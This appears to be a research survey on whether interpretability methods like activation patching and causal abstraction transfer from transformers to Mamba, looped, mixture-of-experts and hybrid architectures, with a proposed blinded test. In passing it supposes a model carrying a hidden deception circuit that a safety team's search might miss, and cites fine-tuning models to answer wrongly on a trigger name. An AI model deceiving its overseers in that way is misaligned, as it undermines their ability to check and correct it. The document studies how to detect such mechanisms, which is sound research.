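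The framework also gives many methods a common language. It describes causal mediation analysis as a chain of three variables, in which the input affects a mediator and the mediator affects the output. Ablation is a model with an input, an output and a switch that records whether the researcher has knocked out a component. Path patching is a set of nested interchange interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one of a family of scores, and researchers can choose another by changing the similarity measure, the sample of interventions or the averaging method. If a new architecture needed a new method, researchers could describe that method in the same terms and compare it directly with the old ones.

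The framework also leaves the unit of analysis open. A unit can be a single neuron, a direction in activation space or a whole component, provided that a researcher can intervene on each unit separately. Geiger and colleagues worry that the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features as directions or linear subspaces, is too restrictive to build into the theory. They would allow non-linear maps where linear ones fail, and would test by experiment whether a particular way of dividing up a network is useful. On this view, the theory still applies to architectures without attention heads because it doesn't depend on them, though their absence is inconvenient.

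A further argument comes from the need to compare architectures. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy on a task reveals little about why one architecture succeeds and another fails. When they tested seven architectures on recalling information from earlier in the text, they found that two designs can score about the same but compute the answer differently. Comparing mechanisms requires a test that makes sense for every design, so they intervened at places that all seven share, such as the input and output of each layer and of the part of the layer that moves information between tokens (attention in a transformer, the state-space block in Mamba).

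Behavioural tests also apply to every architecture, but they can't show how a network works inside. Geiger and colleagues discuss LIME, a popular method that explains a model by fitting a simpler one to its inputs and outputs. By design, LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically, even if they work differently inside. Interventions are unusual because they apply to every architecture and are also sensitive to what happens inside the network.

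Arora and colleagues want a tool for understanding and improving architectures, and Geiger and colleagues want a theoretical foundation for interpretability. Neither team presents its work as a safeguard against changes in architecture, but an argument for that use can be reconstructed from it. If the definitions, access to a network's internals and a common test all remain usable when the architecture changes, researchers keep much of their ability to check claims about what a network computes.

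### Generality as a formality

The freedom to choose any alignment map between a network and an algorithm makes the framework general, but it can also make its test too easy to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Since every hypothesis would then pass, the test is informative only when researchers restrict the maps, and their choice of restriction is an assumption about how the network encodes information.

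Sutter and colleagues describe three such assumptions. The privileged bases hypothesis treats individual neurons as the natural units, so the researcher can pick out groups of neurons without transforming the activations. The linear representation hypothesis allows a change of axes first, which distributed alignment search (DAS) learns. The non-linear representation hypothesis allows any invertible function. Early work on causal abstraction relied on neurons and later work on linear subspaces, often without stating the assumption. A DAS result therefore supports the claim that a network implements an algorithm only on the assumption that the network stores the algorithm's variables in linear subspaces.

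The assumption is hard to check independently. Geiger and colleagues would settle it by experiment, but the obvious experiment, a causal abstraction analysis, must itself start from an assumption about encoding. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing the results of several kinds of map. In one of their experiments, the linear map tracked the network's real performance more closely than the non-linear map, which inclined them towards the linear hypothesis, though they say they can't justify this formally.

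Researchers who used probes met the same problem years ago. A more flexible probe extracts more information from the activations, but the probe rather than the network may have computed some of it. People proposed controls for memorisation, explicit trade-offs between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and measures based on description length. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these settled the debate, so there is no agreed solution to adopt.

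Their advice is to decide case by case. A researcher with reason to believe that the relevant features are linear may restrict the maps to linear ones. Anyone else has to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity. This advice is hard to apply to a new architecture, because reasons to expect linear features come largely from experience. If most of that experience is with transformers, an IIA of 90% on an unfamiliar design would mean less than the same score on GPT-2, even though the calculation is identical.

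Sutter and colleagues do not take this last step, and the history only partly supports it. They trace the linear representation hypothesis to work from 2016, a year before the transformer appeared, so researchers did not first learn it from transformers. The argument requires only the weaker premise that much of the evidence for relying on linear maps in language models comes from transformers and may not hold for other architectures. That seems plausible given how little of the field studies them. Sutter and colleagues also point out that neural networks of every architecture compute non-linear functions, so there is no reason in principle why they should store information linearly.

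### Which claims the evidence supports

Even with the right map, a successful intervention supports a narrower claim than people often infer. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers correlations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the rung above. The paper's main example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests.

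| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | A researcher can decode refusal from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold against new jailbreaks |
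| On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on that run | The change would work on other prompts |

Activation patching belongs in the middle row. Joshi and colleagues say that the claims in the bottom row are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. That seems too strict for a single prompt and a change the researcher has already chosen, because a researcher with full access can rerun a deterministic network on the same prompt with that change and see what happens. Bottom-row claims become difficult to verify when they cover prompts that nobody has rerun.

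Joshi and colleagues' other main concept is identifiability. Evidence identifies an answer if it rules out the alternatives, but it often rules out only some. If a layer's activations predict refusal, the layer might cause refusal, or an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and refusal. Patching can distinguish these two cases, but it can't always distinguish two mechanisms that respond alike to every intervention the researcher tried. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

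Barez and colleagues describe an example of this in practice, from research on small networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes clock arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Reverse engineering should be easiest in cases like this, where the networks are small and the mathematical task is precisely defined.

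Joshi and colleagues write about language models and whether findings hold on new inputs, so applying their argument to new architectures is an inference, though a natural one. If patching a layer of one transformer supports a claim only about that model under the tested conditions, it gives even less support to claims about a network with different parts. Researchers could use the same methods on the new network, but they would have to repeat the interventions rather than rely on the old results.

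### A check that needs something to check

A person has to supply DAS with the algorithm and the site, so its value on a new architecture depends on what else people know about it. This reason for doubt applies regardless of how networks encode information. No single work here makes the whole argument, but several make parts of it.

Unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders still require a hypothesis. As Geiger and colleagues note, someone still has to work out which features correspond to which variables. Ablation has a related limit, since it can show that a network uses a concept but not how.

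The work of Arora and colleagues shows how comparing architectures can suggest a good hypothesis. They suspected that Mamba's short convolution was essential for recall partly because Based, another design that did well, also has one. They then tested this with interventions. Someone who had only the list of numerical operations could have run the same interventions but would have had less reason to start with the convolution.

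Knowing the design also affects how to interpret a result. Barez and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each activation to a few of them. Patching one layer can change which experts later layers use. The output then changes partly because of the patched information and partly because the computation takes a different route, and the usual score combines the two effects. A layer can have from 8 to more than 256 experts, so there are also far more possible pathways to search. Many current language models use this design, so the problem already exists in transformers.

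Other architectures raise different difficulties. Many interpretability studies measure a model's behaviour by its next token, such as "yes" or "no" in reply to a harmful request. Diffusion language models produce tokens at many positions at once and refine them over several steps, so researchers need another measure. For state-space and recurrent models, Barez and colleagues consider it an open question how to trace a cause through repeated updates of the state. Researchers can easily copy activations in all of these networks, but they need to understand the architecture to decide what to copy and what to measure.

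The dependence on hypotheses matters most when a search finds nothing. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that reports finding no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computation. A circuit could still be in the other 70%. They recommend that the team state exactly what it searched. That might be hard on an unfamiliar architecture, because the team may not know which kinds of mechanism it failed to consider.

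One reasonable reply is that a researcher with a computational graph can patch every component in turn, without a theory about where to look. This does find components that matter, but the researcher still has to choose the input pairs, the size of the components and the explanation to test. Even a method that only checks hypotheses is valuable if people or AI systems can produce many guesses about a new network and the method reliably rejects the wrong ones.

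### The questions in dispute

Under all three views, the methods are well defined for any network that can be written as a computational graph, but the views differ on five questions.

1. Do the methods run on other architectures and give sensible answers there? The case for protection needs more than a procedure that finishes without an error. Patching should single out some components over others, and the results should hold up on new inputs.
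2. Where do the hypotheses come from? If researchers can find them by systematic search, or carry them over from transformers, then the lack of familiar parts costs time but little else. If they come mainly from years of experience with one architecture, each new design will start with a period in which the methods have little to test.
3. Does the choice of component change the conclusion? Geiger and colleagues leave the unit of analysis open. That freedom is harmless if different reasonable choices lead to the same account of the network. If they lead to different accounts, someone who does not know the architecture could easily settle on the wrong one.
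4. Are linear maps enough? If they work across very different designs, researchers can keep the restriction that gives DAS its content. If they fail on some, researchers will need more flexible maps, and a match will count for less.
5. Can a researcher recognise a false success? A high IIA looks the same whether the map has found a variable that the network uses or has produced the right outputs in some other way. In a transformer, earlier findings about the same heads and layers can cast doubt on a suspicious result. In a new design, the warning would have to come from controls built into the experiment.

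## Applying the methods to networks without attention

Mamba is a useful test of whether activation patching gives sensible results outside the transformer, because it performs about as well as transformers of the same size but has no attention heads or MLPs. Several teams have tried interpretability methods on it since 2024. Most of the methods ran after modest changes, and those that didn't depended on attention.

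### Factual recall in Mamba and in a transformer

Sen Sharma and colleagues ran one of the first detailed tests, comparing Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They sampled 400 facts of six kinds, including the sports people play, countries' capitals and companies' headquarters. In one example, the clean prompt is "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model completes with "basketball". Replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé gives a corrupted prompt whose answer is "soccer". They restored clean activations in the corrupted run and averaged the indirect effect over all 400 facts.

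Restoring Mamba's residual stream had a large effect at two sites. The late site is in the later layers at the last token of the prompt, where a large effect is expected because the output is so close. The early site is in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. It is more informative because the model still has to carry the information from there to a later token. Meng, Bau and colleagues had found the same two sites in GPT models.

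Sen Sharma and colleagues then restored three activations inside the Mamba blocks, ten neighbouring layers at a time. The table compares the results with the usual pattern in transformers.

| Activation restored | Early site | Late site |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba: output of the whole block | Strong | Strong |
| Mamba: output of the state-space step | Weak | Strong |
| Mamba: gate | Very weak | Weaker still |
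| Transformer: attention output | Weak | Strong |
| Transformer: MLP output | Strong | Weak |

The state-space step in Mamba behaves much like attention. In a transformer, the MLP output has a strong effect only at the early site, which supports a popular account of factual recall in which MLPs look up facts about the subject and attention later moves the answer to the end of the prompt. Mamba shows the same two stages, but it has no separate component for the first, since none of its activations has a strong effect only at the early site.

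To find out which parts matter at each stage, the researchers restored the residual stream at one layer while holding one of the three activations at its corrupted values, which blocked that route. At the last token of the subject, before about layer 27, blocking any of the three greatly reduced the effect of the restoration. Holding the block output at its corrupted values reduced it most, partly because this also blocks the other two routes. The roles of different layers were easier to separate than the roles of the components. Up to layer 46, restoring the residual stream had an effect at the subject but almost none at the end of the prompt. After layer 46, the effect at the end of the prompt jumped to 1. This change was more abrupt than the one in Pythia.

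They also tried to edit facts with ROME, which inserts a new fact by making a small change to one weight matrix. In a transformer, that matrix belongs to an MLP, and the gate looked like the closest counterpart in Mamba because its small effect was concentrated at the subject and its output does not pass through the token-mixing part of the same layer. But edits to the gate's matrix suddenly became less effective at some middle layers. On 2,000 test facts, edits to the block's output matrix worked best. The analogy with transformers would have led them to the wrong matrix, and they found the better one only by trying the alternatives. These results only loosely support the patching results, because earlier work on transformers found that the best places to edit are often not the ones that patching identifies.

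A third test replaced the computation from the subject's representation to the answer with a single linear map, estimated from five examples. The map reproduced more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the task produces the early site. A model that reads from left to right can identify the subject only when it reaches the end of the name, which is also a useful point to retrieve facts about the subject. If they are right, future architectures that read in this order should have an early site too. One Mamba model and a handful of transformers are not much evidence for such a general claim, but the claim is easy to test on a new architecture.

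### Cutting one connection between tokens

Attention knockout was harder to transfer to Mamba, which has no attention scores to change. In a transformer, each attention head computes a score for how much token q draws on an earlier token k. Setting that score to minus infinity makes the attention weight zero, so q no longer draws on k in that head but can still draw on every other token.

It does have something similar. The state-space step is linear once the input has fixed its factors, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much the step's input at token k contributes to its output at token q:

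contribution = C_q × (A_q × … × A_(k+1)) × B_k × c_k

Here c_k is the input to the step at token k, B_k controls how much of it enters the state, each A shrinks the state at one later token, and C_q reads out the result at token q. Subtracting this contribution from the output at q should cut the connection from k to q.

When Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to block information from token k in Mamba, the model could often still use that token in copying and recall tasks. This happened because the convolution before the state-space step mixes each token with the three before it, so information about token k also enters through the inputs for the next three tokens. Those contributions are hard to subtract because a non-linear function follows the convolution, and its output generally can't be divided exactly into the parts that came from each token.

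Researchers blocked information in Mamba from passing from token k to all later tokens by replacing the convolution's input at k with its average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. On 700 facts, blocking the tokens that express the relation, such as "professionally played", in early and middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject had the largest effect in the earliest layers, where Mamba has to combine the tokens of the name, and again around layers 43 to 48, where it passes information about the subject to later tokens. Information flows similarly in transformers. But the intervention also changes the representations of every token between k and the end of the prompt, so it can't show that information went straight from the subject to the last token.

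They conclude that transformer methods carry over, with qualifications. Replacing an activation worked almost unchanged. Cutting a single connection worked in transformers because attention computes a separate number for each pair of tokens, which a new architecture may not do.

### A circuit for keeping track of names

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for a whole circuit in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. They used a harder version of the task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, then Lauren and Isaac give away a necklace, and the text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Lucas". Their model, mamba-370m, has 48 layers and answers about 96% of these prompts correctly.

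Patching each layer's input and zeroing each layer's output both suggested that layers 0 and 39 were important. To test whether these layers move information between tokens or process each token separately, the researchers started from a run in which every layer's convolution received corrupted inputs. They then restored the original inputs one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer that most improved accuracy, until accuracy reached about 90%. They repeated this for each type of prompt and corruption. Layers 15 and 39 were in every resulting set of restored layers, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets. Layer 0 therefore matters mostly for how it processes each token separately.

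In layer 39 of Mamba, a similarity measure suggested that the state picks up each name one token late. Either an earlier layer had already moved the names, or layer 39's own convolution was moving them. A convolution is a weighted sum over the current token and a few earlier ones, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could patch each term separately. The effect came from the previous token's term, which meant that layer 39 was shifting the names. This resembles the first step of the induction mechanism in transformers, where a head marks each token with the one before it. The researchers do not know why Mamba does it here.

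Next, they tried to change the answer to a name of their choice. For each name, they took 50 to 100 prompts and averaged the input to layer 39's state-space step at the token after the name. They then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another. The new name scored higher than the original more than 95% of the time. This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, since damage alone would rarely produce the chosen name.

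The averages were interchangeable among the three names in the first sentence, but much less so with the repeated names in the second. The convolution in layer 39 does not reach far enough back to distinguish a first mention from a second, so an earlier layer must supply that information, though the researchers didn't trace how. They also found that the convolution's weight for the furthest of its four tokens was always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code. A graph based on the published design would therefore include a connection that has no effect.

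Finally, they adapted two automatic methods. The first estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, and they kept the smallest set that gave 85% accuracy. The second tests connections one by one and removes those that matter least. The final circuit scored 88% on held-out prompts. Automatic search can find a working circuit in a network without attention, but it only produces a list of connections, and someone still has to work out what each one does.

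### Methods that need only a residual stream

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested steering vectors, tuned lenses and probes on Mamba and on RWKV, whose recurrent update is based on a simplified form of attention. They left the study of circuits for later work.

Steering, tuned lenses and probes all worked about as well as in transformers. Steering shifted the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in a transformer of the same size, and for some behaviours, such as flattering the user, it had little effect in either model. Tuned lenses predicted the next token more accurately in later layers, as they do in transformers. To test the probes, the researchers fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on easy questions without the name could still pick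 out the right answers to hard questions that included it. They averaged 0.71 in Mamba and 0.67 in the transformer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state directly, which is impossible in a transformer. This worked, but steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

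These results are encouraging but cover a narrow range of designs. The researchers point out that the tuned lens depends on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers. The early site in Mamba also appeared in the residual stream. These results show that several methods work without attention, but not how well they would work on a network that has no residual stream or does not process text token by token.

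### Bottlenecks in Mamba

More recently, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used patching to check circuits that other methods had suggested. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, they looked for places where Mamba-130M passes information through too few dimensions, and identified layer 20 of 24. Ablating a parameter in that layer that controls how strongly new inputs update the state changed the model's output hundreds of times as much as the corresponding ablations in layers 19 and 21.

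They then tested two sets of dimensions, one found with a sparse autoencoder and the other with probes. They copied the activations of these dimensions from one input to another at the same layer. In a separate test, they set the activations to zero.

| Circuit found with | Causal effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Probes | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

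Mohan and colleagues conclude that no single circuit is sufficient and that Mamba's behaviour comes from several working together. The scores are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right. The appendix that reports the scores gives no formulas, so nobody can compare the 0.65 with an indirect effect measured in another study. It also gives no scores for randomly chosen groups of the same number of dimensions, which would show how much of the effect comes from patching any group of that size.

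The main experiment multiplied selected dimensions in layer 20 by 2 or by 5 and raised benchmark scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models. However, the method picked out 668 of the layer's 768 dimensions as sensitive, which is very wide for a bottleneck. For Mamba alone, the paper reports an average gain of 23.32%, which is higher than the largest gain it reports, 17.5% on a test of following instructions. A separate comparison on the same test shows an accuracy of 72.5% both with and without steering. The study shows that researchers can run these interventions on a state-space model, but it adds little evidence that the results are reliable.

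It also reports that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba and a transformer. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They matched each of 12,288 features in Mamba-130m with the most similar feature in Pythia-70m and classed 99.98% as aligned. But they set the threshold for "aligned" after seeing the scores, and the best-matched pair was active together on only 41% of the tokens where either was active. They also didn't measure how much overlap to expect by chance or intervene on the features. It is still unclear whether the two architectures learn the same features, but patching doesn't require shared features, since the researcher can repeat the experiment on each network.

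### Finding the matching activation in a recurrent network

Patching assumes that an activation in one run has a counterpart in another. In a transformer, the counterpart is the same component's activation at the same layer and token position. In other architectures, the counterpart can be less obvious.

Ordinary recurrence causes little trouble. Suppose a network has one number as its state and updates it at each step by the rule

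new state = 0.5 × old state + input

In this example, a recurrent network starts from 0 and computes each state as 0.5 times the previous state plus the current input. The base inputs 1, 0, 2 produce the states 1, 0.5, 2.25, and the source inputs 4, 0, 2 produce 4, 2, 3. Unrolling the network in time gives each state its own node, even though every step uses the same weight of 0.5. Copying the first source state into the base run changes the later states to 2 and 3. Changing the shared weight would be a different experiment because it would affect every step.

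In the example, the patched run ends at 3, like the source run. This outcome was guaranteed, because the state is all the network carries forward from earlier inputs and the later inputs are the same in both runs. Patching a complete state is therefore as uninformative as restoring the last layer of a transformer. A researcher learns more by patching part of the state, or the state of one layer among many.

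The other risk comes from selective models such as Mamba, in which the current token sets the factor that shrinks the state. If the third token sets the factor to 0, the final state is 2 regardless of the patch, so the patch has no effect on the output, even though the state held the information until the third token erased it. Patching at several time steps would reveal this. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched layer 39's state at every position for a similar reason, and found that the state carried each name from the token after that name to the end of the prompt.

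### Loops and cycles

Looped transformers pass their activations through the same layers several times before producing an output, so that a small set of weights can do more computation. Identifying an activation in such a network therefore requires a loop number as well as a layer and a token position. If the base run takes four loops and the source run takes six, researchers could match the fourth loop of each run, which compares activations after equal amounts of computation, or the last loop of each, which compares activations at equal distances from the output. Both are valid, but they can give different results, so researchers should report which one they used.

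*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the state after each layer block in these models often approaches its own fixed value, so the model repeats nearly the same cycle in every loop. Within a loop, the blocks often go through stages like those of an ordinary transformer. When a model has settled into such a cycle, the exact loop number matters less, and knowledge of ordinary transformers may help a researcher decide where to look.

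Settling can also hide the effect of a patch. If the rule above describes a loop that reads the same input every time, the state settles at 2 for an input of 1 and at 6 for an input of 3. If a researcher copies the 6 once into the run with input 1, the next states are 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, so the change has nearly disappeared by the time the network produces its output. If the researcher puts the 6 back in every loop, the state stays at 6. The single patch tests whether the final output depends on the state at that moment, while the repeated patch tests what the network does when it can't correct the state. If the single patch had a weak effect and the repeated patch a strong one, that would mean the state matters but the network recovers from brief changes to it.

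The same choice arises for a graph with a true cycle, in which two values each depend on the other. On a computer, such a network still runs as a sequence of updates, which a researcher can unroll like any other recurrence. The difficulty is deciding how many updates to include and whether to replace a value at one update or at every update.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines models that work through a problem in internal vectors instead of writing out the steps in words. It identifies each activation by its layer and position, where a position is either an input token or an internal reasoning step, and patches the activations one at a time. For a small model with three layers and an input of n tokens, this takes 4 × (n + 9) patches per corrupted example, or 56 patches for five tokens. Such a sweep is practical for small models and requires no theory about which step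 matters. *Inside the Loop* (2026) and *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) are mechanistic studies of looped transformers, and the second examines how the same weights can perform different computations in different loops.

### Routes that depend on the input

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router selects which experts process each activation. If it sends the base input to expert A and the source input only to expert B, expert A has no output from the source input for a researcher to patch into the base run.

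If the router sends the base input to expert A and the source input to expert B, expert A has no source activation to patch in. Researchers can handle this in at least three ways. They can run expert A on the source anyway, but that creates an activation the network never produced. They can patch the combined output of the whole layer, which always exists but hides the difference between the experts. Or they can patch the router's choice and send the base input to expert B, which tests the routing separately from the information in the input.

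A patch can also change the routing decisions in later layers. To separate this effect from the rest, the researcher can run the experiment twice, once with those decisions allowed to change and once with them fixed to their values in the base run. If the patch raises the score of the right answer by 3 in the first run and by 2 in the second, then 2 of the 3 come through the original routing and the remaining 1 depends on the changed routing. This is path patching applied to the router. It requires no new theory, but the researcher has to know that the network has a router and where it is.

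Hybrid models combine attention with ways of mixing tokens that take less compute. *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on hybrid attention, patches individual attention heads and measures how far the logit difference falls. This standard procedure for transformers also works on hybrids because they still have attention heads, but it doesn't show how to divide up the components that replace attention.

### Getting at the values in fast code

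A value can be a node in the computational graph but be inaccessible in practice. A GPU runs small programs called kernels. When each operation has its own kernel, the results pass through the GPU's main memory, where other software can read or overwrite them. A fused kernel combines several operations and runs faster because it keeps the intermediate results in fast on-chip memory, but ordinary software can't access them there.

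Gu and Dao's code for Mamba does not store the model's states during training, and instead recomputes them when computing gradients. A researcher who wants to use attribution patching on the state must therefore change the implementation.

Some activations can be harder to access in newer code. *Mamba-3* (2026) compares kernels and lists the state-space step and the gate separately for Mamba-2, but as one fused step for Mamba-3. Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the output of the state-space step before gating in the original Mamba, and in Mamba-3 that output would be inside the fused step. The list for Mamba-3 also has no separate convolution, so there is no obvious place to look for the shifted names that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found. The part of a design that an earlier explanation depended on can thus disappear within one family of architectures in about two years.

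Programs that serve models to users pose a similar problem. Researchers usually intervene through hooks, which are functions that run when a part of the network receives its input or produces its output. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) adds this kind of access to vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. Ordinary hooks work in vLLM only in a slower mode that launches operations one at a time. In the normal mode, vLLM replays a recorded sequence of GPU operations, so the tool has to build its own operations into the recording. It can steer the model and capture both the activations between layers and two of the quantities that attention uses. Capturing the attention quantities would be no use on Mamba, which has no attention.

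General libraries for interventions differ in how much they depend on the network's architecture. *pyvene* (2024) describes a library that supports feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent networks as well as transformers. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) introduces NNsight, which wraps an existing model and lets researchers read and change values as it runs. The paper also introduces a service for doing this on remote machines. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds a layer on top of NNsight that gives the parts of more than 50 transformer variants the same names, so that one experiment can run on all of them.

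| Tool | What it makes easier | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| pyvene | Interventions on several broad types of network, including recurrent ones and models that are generating text | Values inside a fused kernel |
| NNsight | Interventions on a model's original code, including some variables within a module | Each model has its own names for its parts, and some fast attention code hides the attention weights |
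| nnterp | The same experiment on many transformers | It expects an attention part and an MLP in every layer, and does not yet give access to router scores |
| MambaLens | Access to Mamba's convolution, gate and state at each token | It is specific to Mamba |

Tools that are easier to use tend to support fewer architectures. nnterp is easy to use because it assumes the layout of a transformer, and MambaLens is a counterpart written by hand for Mamba. For a new architecture, a researcher would probably start with a more general tool, such as NNsight or pyvene, and write a slower, unfused version of any fused kernel.

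Mistakes in this work can go unnoticed. Dumas describes how an update to a popular model library changed the format of some layers' outputs and caused silent errors in many interpretability experiments. nnterp caught the change because it tests each model when it loads, checking for instance that attention weights sum to 1 and that an intervention changes the output. The check on attention weights needs attention layers, but other tests work on any network. Copying an activation from a run into an identical run should change nothing. Copying every input to the output step from the source run should reproduce the source run's answer exactly. A rewritten kernel should give the same outputs as the fast one, apart from small rounding differences. An AI system that could write the new kernel and these tests would remove much of the engineering work, but someone would still have to choose what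 to patch.

### An experiment to settle the question

People designed every architecture in these studies, and the language models that researchers have patched are all far smaller than today's leading systems. The researchers also knew how the networks worked before they started, and a stronger test would withhold that information from them.

One team would prepare networks with known algorithms, either by setting the weights by hand or by training each network to respond correctly to chosen interventions. For each task, it would use two algorithms with identical outputs, such as the two ways of solving the equality task. It would implement each in a transformer, a state-space model, a looped model and a design from an automated search, preferably one without a residual stream. A second team that had never seen the new design would then do the following.

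1. Receive the program and weights for each network, with no diagram and no meaningful names for the parts.
2. Spend the same amount of time and computing power on each one.
3. Name the algorithm and the places that hold its variables, and predict the results of interventions on new pairs of inputs.
4. Run those interventions, and only then learn which algorithm the first team had used.

Some of the networks should have random weights or use an algorithm not on the list, so that "none of these" is sometimes the right answer. The main scores would be how often the second team named the right algorithm and how often it accepted a wrong one.

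Similar scores on the new design and the transformer would be strong evidence that the methods carry over. If the team could find important components in every network but identify the algorithm only in the transformer, patching would carry over but not the knowledge needed to interpret its results. The worst result would be if the team confidently accepted more wrong answers on the new design than on the transformer, because a safety team in that position would not know it had a problem.

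Algorithms that people build into small networks are tidier than those large networks learn, so the teams should also test a naturally trained language model with the new architecture. Sen Sharma and colleagues predict that if the model reads from left to right, patching will reveal an early site at the last token of the subject's name.

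## Where hypotheses come from without familiar heads and layers

Patching can test a guess about a network, but researchers need the guess first. In a transformer, they get many of their guesses from attention heads, which provide a ready-made list of parts and attention weights that show which earlier tokens each head draws on. A state-space model or a new architecture may provide neither.

### What attention contributed to a well-known circuit

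The GPT-2 small circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* shows how much these clues can matter. The task of completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" suggests an algorithm: list the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. *Interpretability in the Wild* worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that mattered at each step.

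Path patching identified a few late heads that directly affect the output. At the last token, these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name, so the researchers guessed that they copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers. They then designed a test that depended on knowing how a head works. They took the representation of a name early in the network, multiplied it by the matrices that determine what a head writes, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The same name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

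The next guess also relied on the design of a head. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, then mixes those tokens' value vectors. Other heads can influence a name mover through its queries, keys or values. The researchers set aside the values, which seemed only to copy names, and the keys, because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to carry much information about the task. Patching the queries alone led them to four heads that attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to that name.

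The researchers drew on earlier work on induction heads when they traced what feeds those four heads. Two of the heads they found attend from the second "John" to the token after the first "John", here "and". Induction heads were already known to attend this way and to rely on a partner head in an earlier layer, so the researchers looked for partners by patching the induction heads' keys, and found two. The earlier account of induction heads was only partly right here, since in this circuit they pass on the position of the repeated name instead of predicting the next token.

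The unexpected findings came from patching alone. Two heads reduce the model's preference for the correct name, though nothing in the three-step algorithm suggests that any head would. When the researchers disabled all three name movers together, the logit difference between the names fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They found these backup heads by repeating the path patching with the name movers disabled.

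In this study, patching mostly showed which heads mattered, and attention patterns mostly suggested why. Patching can also locate important layers in Mamba, but explaining what they do takes more work. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso needed two further experiments to learn that one layer shifts names by one token. An attention pattern would probably have shown this shift directly.

The focus on attention also meant that the researchers explained only the heads, although GPT-2 small could not do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first layer. They also ran a greedy search for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap it found was 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation, so the search showed that the explanation was incomplete without suggesting how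 to complete it.

### The cost of searching blind

Patching every head in GPT-2 small once takes 144 runs for each pair of inputs. But single patches can miss redundant parts, and the backup heads appeared only after the researchers had removed three heads together. There are 144 × 143 × 142 / 6 = 487,344 sets of three heads. Mamba-2.8b has channels instead of heads, with 5,120 in each of its 64 layers, or 327,680 in total. The table assumes one pair of inputs and 50 runs per second, which is a generous speed for the larger model.

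| What to patch | Number of runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 3 seconds |
| Sets of three heads in GPT-2 small | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
| Single channels in Mamba-2.8b | 327,680 | 1.8 hours |
| Sets of three channels in Mamba-2.8b | 5.9 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7 million years |

Even in GPT-2 small, nobody could find the whole circuit by trying every combination, because there are about 3 × 10²⁸ sets of 26 heads.

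Comparing a transformer's heads with Mamba's channels makes the transformer look smaller than it is. Pythia-2.8b, the transformer that Sen Sharma and colleagues compared with Mamba, has 32 layers of 10,240 MLP neurons, or 327,680 in total, the same as the number of channels in Mamba. But researchers can start with Pythia's 1,024 heads, a coarse unit that they trust because it has worked in earlier studies. Mamba also has coarse units, and patching the output of each of its 64 blocks takes only 64 runs. However, each block combines several operations, and researchers have less experience dividing blocks into smaller units.

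The numbers grow further when a researcher treats each token position separately. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large transformer, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one once would take 1.7 years at 50 runs per second.

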